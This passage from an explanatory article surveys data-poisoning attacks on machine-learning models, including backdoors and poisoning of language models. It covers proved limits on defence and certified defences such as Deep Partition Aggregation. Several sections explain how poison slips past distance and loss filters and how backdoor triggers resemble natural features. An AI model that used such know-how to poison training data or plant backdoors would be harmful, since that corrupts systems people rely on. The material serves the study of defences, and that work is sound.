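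Neither paper makes the strongest claim, that no defence can limit the harm. That claim covers every kind of defence, including changes to the training method and checks on the finished model, but the experiments tested only filters. It also equates getting past a filter with doing serious damage, but poison can pass because it is too mild to do much. The 2017 paper contradicts the claim, because its calculations put a limit on the harm from any attack within a small budget on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish.

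### Why the budget matters

If the attacker can add unlimited data, the strongest claim is trivially true. Suppose a provider has 1,000 emails correctly labelled as spam or legitimate, and an attacker adds a copy of each one with the opposite label. The provider would have the same 2,000 examples if the original labels were wrong and the attacker's were right. A model that sorts 90% of new mail correctly in the first case would sort 10% correctly in the second, and nothing in the data shows which case is real. No filter or training method can tell them apart without information from outside the dataset, such as a few emails whose labels the provider trusts.

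An attacker who can add no data does no harm, but real attackers can add some. Whether a defence is good enough against them depends on the size of their budget, what that budget restricts, the data, the model and how much harm the defender can tolerate. Steinhardt and colleagues note that if the defender trains on everything without filtering, even one poisoned example can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. Limiting the number of poisoned examples may therefore guarantee very little unless something also limits how extreme each one can be.

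Within such limits, nobody knows in general how much harm a given budget makes unavoidable, whatever the defence. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues could not certify the same filters for Enron and IMDB, but that does not prove that every defence fails. Even some of the more positive theory is conditional. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, DPA is about as good as any defence could be on large datasets if the paper's conjecture is true.

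### How later papers cite the result

The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) gives the mildest reading, that the broken filters suggest only that the field needs more research. Koh and colleagues said the same. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the most accurate of these descriptions, crediting Koh and colleagues with adaptive attacks that evade "the tested" defences.

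Cinà and colleagues list the paper among the adaptive attacks that broke defences, and call for more such attacks to learn the limits of all defences. As of 2022, they counted around fifty defences against backdoors whose trigger is a small patch on an image, only eleven against triggers that are natural features of the scene, and none against indiscriminate clean-label attacks that start from the two-level optimisation problem. This does not show that the last group of attacks is unstoppable, because nobody had yet tested a defence against them.

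*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) uses stronger wording, describing outlier filters as "easily broken" and citing Koh and colleagues and two papers on neural networks. "Easily" is only partly right. Koh and colleagues' KKT attack was fast, but their influence attack was too slow for large datasets, and all three of their attacks relied on the victim's exact training data, which few real attackers would have. The 2022 paper also presents its own defence and reports that it eliminates various attacks, so it is arguing only that one family of defences is weak.

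Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, stretch the result further. They write that others have shown a broad range of data sanitisation to be easy to bypass, and infer that their own attack on neural networks could use the same techniques to avoid detection. This inference needed experimental support, because Koh and colleagues had left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks. Zhao and Lao add that recent work no longer considers data sanitisation "a certified defensive strategy". That is misleading if "certified" has its usual technical meaning, since Steinhardt and colleagues had produced certificates for this kind of defence. Zhao and Lao still do not conclude that defence is impossible, and they recommend regular accuracy checks and combining several models.

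A better use of the paper is to test other attacks against its filters. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tests its attack against the loss filter and other defences.

Papers on language models tend to make more cautious claims about filtering. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls it "plausible" that a dedicated attacker could get round a fixed list of filters, but says that researchers still need to measure how well different filters work. Souly and colleagues also leave filtering to future work. Draganov, Dur and colleagues make the boldest recent claim in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where they say that a defender cannot filter out their poison even when told precisely how it got into the dataset. Their evidence is that the attack survived 11 defences, more than Koh and colleagues tried but still a finite number. They suggest adding audits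 of the trained model, so they presumably do not think that all defence is futile.

Surveys and official documents make broader statements, but usually limit them to the present. When NIST announced its guidance on attacks against AI, it said that "no foolproof method exists as yet". Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) includes a similar assessment that attacks outstrip the available countermeasures "at this stage". Both statements also cover attacks other than poisoning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?* (2022) concludes that we are not, because research is still at a very early stage.

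*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, is more pessimistic. It calls detection "still an unsolved problem" and describes an arms race in which defenders struggle to keep up. Few researchers would dispute that detection is unsolved. But the primer also says that studies "repeatedly" show the best detectors doing only slightly better than chance at realistic levels of poison. For this it cites only a 2025 paper by Cristina Improta on AI code generators, which is weak support for a claim about detectors in general.

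None of these works cites Koh and colleagues for an outright claim that defending against every attack is infeasible, and no other source that does so has been found. The closest statements are narrower. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it infeasible to inspect all of a model's pretraining data by hand, but treats automatic cleaning as an important layer of defence. *Pick your Poison* reports, citing Wu and colleagues, that no defence applied after training can repair every backdoored model. The strong version of the claim seems to arise when people repeat the result but leave out the budget and words such as "tested" and "yet".

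### Does a defence have to stop everything?

The strongest reply to the infeasibility argument is that some attack will always get through, but that this doesn't matter much. Locks and bank vaults are worth having even though a skilled enough burglar can open them. Their owners care about which burglars they keep out and how much they cost.

Security planners already work this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND on how AI companies could protect their research ideas from theft, defines five levels of security. Each is matched to attackers of a certain capability, from amateurs to the most capable states. The study finds that every level brings a meaningful improvement. The first two impose little burden, while the top two would change how a company operates and might require government help.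 The study is not about poisoning, but a similar scale would suit it, with a teenager with fifty fake accounts at the bottom and an attacker who knows the training data and the filter at the top.

The filters that Koh and colleagues broke would have some value on such a scale. Label flipping did little damage on Enron even when only one filter was used, and the loss filter still limited the stronger attacks when the attacker guessed the wrong training method.

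There is also little sign so far that the most capable attackers are at work. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, ran its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Those methods could have missed some attacks. The report also describes people gradually adapting to Gmail's spam classifier, and predicts that the incentives for hidden backdoors will grow.

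The reply works better for some threats than for others. The harm from an indiscriminate attack varies in degree, so a filter that halves the damage is roughly half as useful as a perfect one. With a backdoor, the attacker may need only one success. Attacks can also quickly become easier, because once somebody has published a method, the next attacker doesn't have to invent it.

Defences also have drawbacks. Hershkovitz points out that strict filtering can discard legitimate data and make the model worse, and that intensive checks slow development, so many organisations tolerate some risk of poisoning instead. For them, a filter is worth using if the added difficulty for attackers outweighs the lost data and time. They could not decide that from a proof that some attack could get past the filter.

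## What has been proved about the limits of defence

Some limits on defence have been proved, so they don't depend on which attacks people have tried. In most of the proofs, the attacker makes two different situations produce identical training data, so a learner that does well in one must do badly in the other. The 1,000 emails copied with opposite labels are an extreme case, because the attacker supplies half the data. That example doesn't show what an attacker can do with much less.

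### The error that no learner can avoid

In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that draws labelled examples one at a time. On each draw there is a probability $\eta$ that an adversary substitutes an example of any kind. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can reliably get its error on each class below $\varepsilon$ unless

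$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If the adversary corrupts 3% of the data, the learner cannot avoid an error of $0.03/0.97$, or about 3.1%, however much data or computing power it has. This holds for any learner that chooses from a reasonably varied set of rules, as nearly every useful learner does.

To see why, suppose a provider receives four kinds of message. Lottery offers are spam and personal notes are legitimate. Users regard either newsletters or invoices as spam, but not both, and the provider does not know which. Whichever kind is spam makes up 3.1% of the genuine spam, and the other makes up 3.1% of the genuine legitimate mail. If newsletters are the spam, the attacker inserts invoices labelled as spam and newsletters labelled as legitimate. If invoices are the spam, the attacker does the reverse.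 The provider sees the same training data either way:

| Kind of message | Share of mail labelled spam | Share of mail labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 94% | None |
| Personal notes | None | 94% |
| Newsletters | 3% | 3% |
| Invoices | 3% | 3% |

The provider can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 3.1% of the spam and 3.1% of the legitimate mail.

This is a worst case. A real dataset may not be ambiguous in this way, and if it is, outside information can resolve the ambiguity. If the provider had 100 spam messages whose labels it trusted, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one was a newsletter or an invoice, which would settle the question.

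Much of the difficulty comes from errors being malicious rather than random. Kearns and Li cite a proof by Angluin and Laird that efficient algorithms can learn some kinds of rule even when random mistakes affect nearly half the labels. A malicious adversary can do far more damage to a learner that sees examples of only one class than to one that sees both. Suppose the correct rule is a list of words that must be present or absent, chosen from a vocabulary of 5,000. To keep its error below 10%, a learner that sees only one class can tolerate less than one corrupted example in about 50,000.

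Learners can approach the limit, but only with a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that tolerates a corruption rate within $\Delta$ of the limit needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is by the largest number of inputs the rules can label in every possible combination. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term.

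In this model, the adversary can corrupt only a random selection of examples. An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt is at least as strong, and might, for instance, replace the most informative ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare how the two kinds of attacker affect efficient learning algorithms in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* They find that the answer differs greatly depending on whether the learner must cope with every possible distribution of data or only with one fixed in advance.

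### Why 3% poison did far more damage on Enron

The floor of 3.1% is far below the 24% error that Koh and colleagues produced on Enron. They remarked that a learner which directly minimised its number of mistakes would have suffered much less, and the reasoning is short. Let $e$ be the error rate of the best rule on the clean training data. On a mixture in which a share $\eta$ is poison, that rule gets at most $(1-\eta)e + \eta$ of the examples wrong, even if it gets all the poison wrong. The learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the mixture, so its error rate $e'$ on the clean part satisfies

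$$(1-\eta)\,e' \le (1-\eta)\,e + \eta, \quad\text{which gives}\quad e' \le e + \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The added error is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$, the same expression as Kearns and Li's lower bound. So on the training set, minimising mistakes is about as good as any defence can be in the worst case. Kearns and Li give a looser guarantee for new data. Any rule that nearly minimises mistakes on a large enough sample has an error below $\varepsilon$ if $\eta$ is less than $\varepsilon/4$. With 3% corruption, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 12%.

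Minimising mistakes is hard. Moving a boundary slightly usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so an algorithm gets little indication of which way to move it. Kearns and Li show that even for rules that are simple lists of required words, getting close to the limit efficiently is at least as hard as finding a better approximation for set cover, a standard hard problem in computer science.

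Practical learners therefore minimise a smoother loss that has no upper limit, such as the one in the Enron experiments. The derivation above counted each poisoned example as at most one mistake. If a poisoned example can have a loss of up to $M$, the extra term becomes $\eta M/(1-\eta)$, ignoring regularisation. With $M = 20$ and 3% poison, that is 0.62. The average loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so this guarantees only that poisoning raises that bound by at most 62 percentage points, which is nearly useless.

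In the Enron result, most of the 21 percentage points of extra error came from the loss function and the range of poisoned data the filters allowed. The result therefore doesn't show that 3% poison must cause that much error. A defender might still be unable to avoid it in practice, because the safer method may take too long to run.

### Estimating an average in many dimensions

Distance filters also become weaker as the number of features grows. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent bell-curve features, poisoning 3% of the data could move the average by 3 standard deviations, even if the poisoned examples were no further from the centre than genuine ones.

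With $d$ such features, an example's squared distance from the centre is the sum of $d$ squared values that average one each, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{d}$. If a share $\eta$ of the data is poison, all at that distance and in the same direction, it moves the average by $\eta\sqrt{d}$. With 100 features, a 3% share moves the average by 0.3 standard deviations. A shift of 3 standard deviations would be far more serious, since only about one genuine example in 740 lies that far out in the chosen direction.

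Using a median instead of an average does not solve the problem. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) notes that the errors of the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median grow with the number of features. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each feature separately. If all the poison lies above the middle, a 3% share moves each median by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Over 10,000 features, these shifts combine to a distance of about 3.9, even larger than the shift in the filtered average. Tukey's median, which looks for a point that is central from every direction, avoids this growth if the share of outliers is small enough, but computing it is impractical with many features.

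Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand corrupted data, also offers efficient methods that avoid it. These methods use patterns across the examples instead of testing each one separately. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. Clean data in this example have a variance of about one in every direction, but the poison that moved the average by 3 units would raise the variance in its own direction to about 292. The algorithm can then remove examples that lie far out in that direction and check again.

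An attacker could try to avoid this by moving the average less. Poison concentrated at one point that shifts the average by $s$ adds about $s^2(1-\eta)/\eta$ to the variance. With 3% poison, a shift of 0.1 adds only about 0.3 to the variance, so the attack is much harder to detect but also does much less harm.

For data like these, the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives an error proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$, regardless of the number of features. With 3% corruption, that is a constant times about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 3 standard deviations for the distance filter. Algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, which form a broad class, would take impractically long to achieve a smaller error.

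These methods depend on knowing something about the clean data. A variance of 292 is suspicious only because the defender knows it should be about one. Real email varies far more in some directions than in others, and the defender may not know how much variation is natural. Some methods require less knowledge, such as an upper limit on the variance. For classification, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* cites proofs that an algorithm can learn linear classifiers from poisoned data if the clean data are spread equally in all directions and follow a log-concave distribution, which roughly means one with a single peak and thin tails.

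### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally. They define a backdoor as successful if adding the trigger to new inputs changes the model's answers as intended, while the model's performance on ordinary inputs stays about the same.

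Features that nobody planted can have similar effects. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can mistake other objects for a tennis ball if somebody adds a small tennis ball to the picture. Khaddaj and colleagues also added computer-generated hats to some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels, and the trained models then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. But a collection of cat photographs might well include some cats in hats anyway.

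Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples rather than a formal theorem, but the reasoning is sound. If exactly the same photographs could have entered the dataset without an attacker, a detector that examines only the dataset must flag them in both cases or in neither. In practice, an attacker may leave traces. The researchers describe their own altered pictures as only "somewhat" realistic, and suggest that more careful editing could make them look untouched.

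The argument proves a limit on detection, but the harm may still be avoidable. A defender could remove every photograph of a cat in a hat, poisoned or not, and accept that the model will make more mistakes on real cats in hats. Records of who supplied each photograph might also help, because they add information from outside the dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors must rely on some assumption, and they identify four in existing work:

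| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the neural network | An adaptive attack keeps them together |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker uses certain clean-label attacks |
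| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

The assumption about common features applies to certified defences. If it fails, their certificates remain valid, but the defender must accept lower accuracy or protection against only a few poisoned examples.

They based their own detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so a detector would have no basis for singling out the trigger.

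To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, and usually discarded the most suspicious 10% of the data. They tested eight attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images containing the trigger. The detector raised this to 83% to 85%, but reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence by Jin and colleagues did slightly better against six of the attacks, but reached only 71% against one of the others.

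The assumption failed in one of these experiments. With 5% of the images poisoned, half of the poisoned images were already enough to teach the model the trigger, so adding more had almost no effect and the trigger appeared to have no strength. Training on random 30% samples instead fixed the problem. But the researchers diagnosed it by checking their scores against a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender would not have. They also tested only standard attacks, none designed to evade this detector.

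### Spare capacity and what filtering has to do with it

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that whether a backdoor can exist depends on how much a model can memorise without changing its behaviour on ordinary data. If a nonsense word never appears in ordinary mail, for example, a spam filter can give it any weight without affecting how it classifies ordinary messages. An attacker can therefore make the word a trigger.

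A model's memorisation capacity is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which it could assign any labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. A linear classifier with 5,000 weights, trained on mail that varies in only 4,000 independent directions, has a capacity of at least 1,000 if the attacker can add anything to a message.

If the capacity for the available triggers is at least one, a backdoor attack provably exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on how flexible the model is and how reliably the attacker wants the trigger to work, not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can become very small as the dataset grows. This resembles the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found for language models, but it does not explain their finding, because the theorem covers two-class classifiers that fit their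 training data perfectly.

If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the paper's definition of success. Certain linear classifiers, for example, have zero capacity when clean data can appear anywhere in the input space, because no unused region is left for a trigger. However, the definition requires a model that fits every clean and poisoned example without error, so the theorem does not rule out a backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy.

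Detection is possible in Manoj and Blum's work because the defender, unlike the one Khaddaj and colleagues describe, knows which changes to an input could be triggers. The defender looks for a model that still gives the correct answer after any of these changes. With enough data, the defender either finds such a model or, if none fits the data well, concludes that the dataset is corrupt. The search may take too long for complicated models.

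Given the same knowledge, filtering and robust training are nearly equivalent. A defender whose filter removes enough of the poison can train a model that resists every possible trigger. Conversely, a training method that produces such a model can be used to build a filter, although the proof requires the method to cope with twice as much poison as the filter will face. At least in this setting, then, a better training method does not avoid the problem of identifying poison.

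### How much poison is a lethal dose

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate depends on how much clean data the task requires. Suppose the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that no defence that trains on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, and that an attacker who exceeds this limit can reduce the learner to guessing. If a task needs 500 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

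The reason is roughly that if one example in $n$ is poisoned, any $n$ examples will include a poisoned one on average. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. The conjecture covers only learners that use the labels in the training data. This excludes, for example, a program that calls every message spam, which can't be poisoned because it learns nothing from the data.

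The paper gives proofs for three idealised tasks. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. It needs about $k$ clean examples, and an attacker can defeat it by poisoning about one example in $k$. In the second, the learner has to memorise separate labels for $m$ unrelated inputs, and the same holds with $m$ in place of $k$. In the third, the learner has to classify examples whose classes form round clouds of equal size.

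A more general argument starts with two possible distributions of clean data that call for different answers. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by altering a share $\delta$ of it.

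This supports the conjecture but does not prove it in general, because a learner may need far more than $1/\delta$ examples. For example, suppose one coin lands heads 51% of the time and another 49%. The difference $\delta$ is 0.02, so $1/\delta$ is 50, but telling the coins apart with reasonable confidence takes thousands of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, $N/n$ would be about four. Yet the attacker would have to alter about 200 tosses to make one coin look like the other, and altering four would hardly ever change which side was in the majority. The formula $N/n$ therefore seems better suited to tasks with fairly reliable labels.

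### Attackers who know which answer they want to change

The limits are stricter when the attacker targets a particular input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees both the training set and the test example before altering a share $\eta$ of the training data. The learner doesn't know which example the attacker has chosen.

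Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if some available rule classifies everything correctly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can concentrate the poison. If a dataset is split equally among ten unrelated kinds of message, an attacker who targets only one kind can corrupt 10% of its examples by poisoning 1% of the whole dataset.

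Chornomaz and colleagues consider what they call the agnostic case, in which even the best rule makes some mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that in this case every deterministic learner, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same training data, can be made to fail almost completely. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict one more. The number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000. An attacker who knows that the next toss is heads can alter about 100 tosses, or 1% of the data, so that tails are in the majority. A learner that predicts the majority result will then nearly always be wrong, rather than half the time. With a million tosses, altering 0.1% is enough.

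Making random choices can protect a learner from poisoning. In the coin example with a 1% budget, the learner could pick 100 tosses at random and predict whichever side came up more often. On average, only one of those tosses would be poisoned, which is usually too few to change the result. For more complicated tasks, the learner chooses a rule at random, strongly favouring rules that make fewer mistakes on the training data. Small changes to the data then change the chance of each answer only slightly.

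Chornomaz and colleagues prove that randomised learners can keep the excess error (the error beyond that of the best available rule) to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$. They also prove that no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Randomised learners can achieve this guarantee even if the attacker sees their random choices in advance. More data does not remove the limit if the poisoned share stays the same.

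Leaving out constants, the formulas for $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$ give an error of about 1% when a perfect rule exists and an excess error of about 10% when it does not. A linear classifier over 5,000 words has a VC dimension of about 5,000, so both bounds reach 100% and guarantee nothing when the attacker controls around 0.02% of the data. The error on real email is unlikely to be that high, because the worst case requires thousands of inputs whose labels cannot be predicted from one another. The positive result also ignores computing time, so it is not a practical defence for a large model.

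### Which results limit filters and which limit any learner

The limit shown by the mean-estimation example applies only to methods that test each example separately or treat each feature separately. Robust statistics can do much better if the defender knows enough about the clean data. The argument from natural features applies to any method of identifying poison from the dataset alone, but it does not quantify the harm. Manoj and Blum's equivalence between filters and learners holds only for backdoors, and only when the defender knows the possible triggers.

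By contrast, the bounds of Kearns and Li and of Chornomaz and colleagues cover any learner, with or without a filter. They show that no defence can remove all harm in the worst case, and how small that harm can be. The lethal dose conjecture would cover nearly any learner too, but so far it has been proved only in idealised cases.

| Result | What it limits | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
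| Mean estimation in many dimensions | Distance filters and simple medians | Examining the data together, given knowledge of their normal spread |
| Backdoors as natural features | Detection from the dataset alone | Assumptions about triggers or clean data, or outside information |
| Memorisation capacity | Two-class learners that fit their training data perfectly | Less spare capacity, or knowledge of the possible triggers |
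| Malicious errors | Any learner | A smaller poisoned share, or trusted data |
| Targeted poisoning | Any learner | A smaller poisoned share, or a simpler set of rules |
| Lethal dose conjecture | Learners that use the training labels, where proved | Learning from fewer clean examples |

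## Proofs that hold against every attack within a budget

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a certain amount of harm. These certificates are the main evidence against the view that defence is hopeless, though the budgets are usually small.

### A ceiling on the damage to a filtered classifier

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated ceilings on the loss that poisoning can cause in 2017, for linear classifiers trained on filtered data. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so that total cannot exceed the total for any other weights, including cautious ones chosen in advance. Against fixed weights, the attacker does best by repeating the permitted example with the highest loss.

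Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker may add $\epsilon n$ more. Let $F$ be the set of examples that the filter lets through, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $\hat\theta$ the weights that training produces. Then for any weights $\theta$,

$$\text{average clean loss of } \hat\theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

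Every choice of $\theta$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the algorithm searches for the lowest one. It repeatedly finds the worst permitted example for the current weights and adjusts the weights to fit that example better. The examples it collects also form a real attack, and the loss from that attack is a lower bound on the worst case. If the two bounds are close, no other attack can cause much more loss.

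The paper first considers a defender with an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class. It combines the distance-to-centre and slab filters, with limits so strict that, in the paper's illustrations, each excludes 30% of the clean data. No real defender has such a filter, but a real filter is unlikely to stop an attack that gets past this one.

With 30% poison, the ceiling on the average loss was below 0.1 for both MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so fewer than 10% of the clean training examples could be misclassified. The test error under the researchers' own near-optimal attack never exceeded 4%. These datasets are so safe because some set of weights correctly classifies every example the filter lets through, including the poison. In the formula, 0.3 times the worst loss is below 0.1, so the worst loss is below about 0.33, and any example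 with a loss under 1 is classified correctly.

No such weights were found for IMDB, where the class centres lie close together and the filter leaves a large region in which to place poison. An attack with 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the idealised filter. This showed that IMDB was vulnerable, which a high ceiling alone would not have done. For both IMDB and Enron, the ceiling was far above what the best known attack achieved, partly because it allowed fractional word counts.

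The researchers then had the filter estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on MNIST-1-7, where the worst training loss found was 0.13. With 30%, the attack that shifts the class centres raised the test error to 37%, according to the 2017 paper, and the result on Dogfish was almost as bad. The shift tilted the slab, so the attacker could place examples far beyond the other class. The calculation is less rigorous in this setting because the researchers searched for the worst attack partly by random sampling.

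This kind of certificate limits the average loss. It cannot assure the email provider that one particular message will arrive.

### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for each input separately, and it works for neural networks. Their method, usually called DPA, has three steps:

1. Assign every training example to one of $k$ parts by a fixed calculation on the example itself. For pictures, the researchers add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
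2. Train one model on each part, with the examples in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Show each new input to all $k$ models and return the most popular answer.

Because the calculation uses only the example, adding an email to the training set cannot move any other email to a different part. One poisoned email therefore affects only one model.

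Suppose the email provider trains 251 spam filters in this way, and 171 of them call a message legitimate while 80 call it spam. At worst, each poisoned email switches one vote from "legitimate" to "spam", which narrows the gap by two. After 45 poisoned emails the vote is 126 to 125 and the message still arrives, but a 46th could reverse the result. In general, the certificate is half the gap between the top two vote counts, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

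This argument holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker knows the training data, the seeds and the part to which each email will go. It also means that if the provider's data already contains up to 45 poisoned emails, the vote would have been the same without them. Each addition or removal uses one unit of the budget. Altering an email uses two, because the new version may land in a different part. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

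Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack within the budget. The table gives results for DPA and for Finite Aggregation, a refinement of DPA introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

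| Dataset | Training examples | Parts ($k$) | Accuracy of DPA without poison | Budget | Certified by DPA | Certified by Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.8% | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.8% | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 88.8% | 10 | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 5 | 58.1% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
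| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% |

The MNIST results are impressive, since 300 examples are 0.5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, ten pictures are only 0.02% of the training set, whereas the 3% budget from the Enron experiments would be 1,500 pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the defence lowers accuracy substantially even if nobody attacks. Each of the 50 models learns from about 1,000 pictures, and together they classify 70% of new pictures correctly, while a single network trained on all the data can exceed 90%. Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is $k/2$, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. With 250 parts, accuracy without poison falls to 56%, but the vote certifies about 14% of pictures against 50 poisoned examples, twice the maximum possible with 50 parts.

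The defence loses much less accuracy if the defender can trust part of the data. In a second version of DPA, the attacker can change only labels, so every model can safely learn from all the pictures and uses labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and at least half of all test pictures had a certificate against 392 changed labels.

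Finite Aggregation can give stronger guarantees than DPA from the same training data. DPA has to assume that each poisoned example turns a correct vote into a wrong one, because the attacker can pick a part whose model was right. In the strongest version on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues split the data into 1,600 small parts and build 1,600 overlapping training sets from 32 parts each, so every model still sees about 1,000 pictures. A poisoned picture reaches 32 models, or one in 50, the same share as in DPA, but some of those 32 were probably wrong already. If 12 of them already gave the answer the attacker wants, the attacker can gain at most the other 20 votes.

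These gains are at most five percentage points, and they require 32 times as many models, which for MNIST means 38,400 instead of 1,200. At the speed Levine and Feizi report for DPA, training that many one after another on a single graphics processor would take almost nine days instead of under seven hours. The models can train in parallel, but every model must also process each new input.

An older alternative, bagging, trains models on random samples of the data. Its certificates hold only with high probability, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues report that such methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned examples, compared with 46% for DPA.

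All these figures are pessimistic in one way, because they are calculated as if the attacker could reuse the whole budget on each test input. Suppose an attacker can cause either of two messages to be misclassified, but not both. Neither has a certificate, so the certified share is 0%, yet at least one will always be classified correctly. Wang and colleagues found that the difference was small on CIFAR-10 with a single poisoned picture. DPA certified 67.9% of test pictures individually and guaranteed an overall accuracy of 68.8%.

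### Following every path that training could take

Voting requires the defender to train many models, but *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) analyses the ordinary training of a single model. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how each example would shift every parameter, and applies the average shift.

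The simplest version of their method keeps a range for each parameter instead of a single number. Each range starts with only the parameter's known initial value. At every training step, the method calculates the largest and smallest average shift that any permitted poison could cause, and updates the range to allow for both. By the end, the ranges contain every model that a permitted attack could have produced. If all of the models within those ranges classify a message as legitimate, no attack within the budget can change that answer.

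This usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the ranges can become far too wide. The calculation assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, even though the poisoned examples that shift one parameter the most are seldom those that shift another the most. The excess width builds up over many steps, and the guarantees get weaker as networks get larger.

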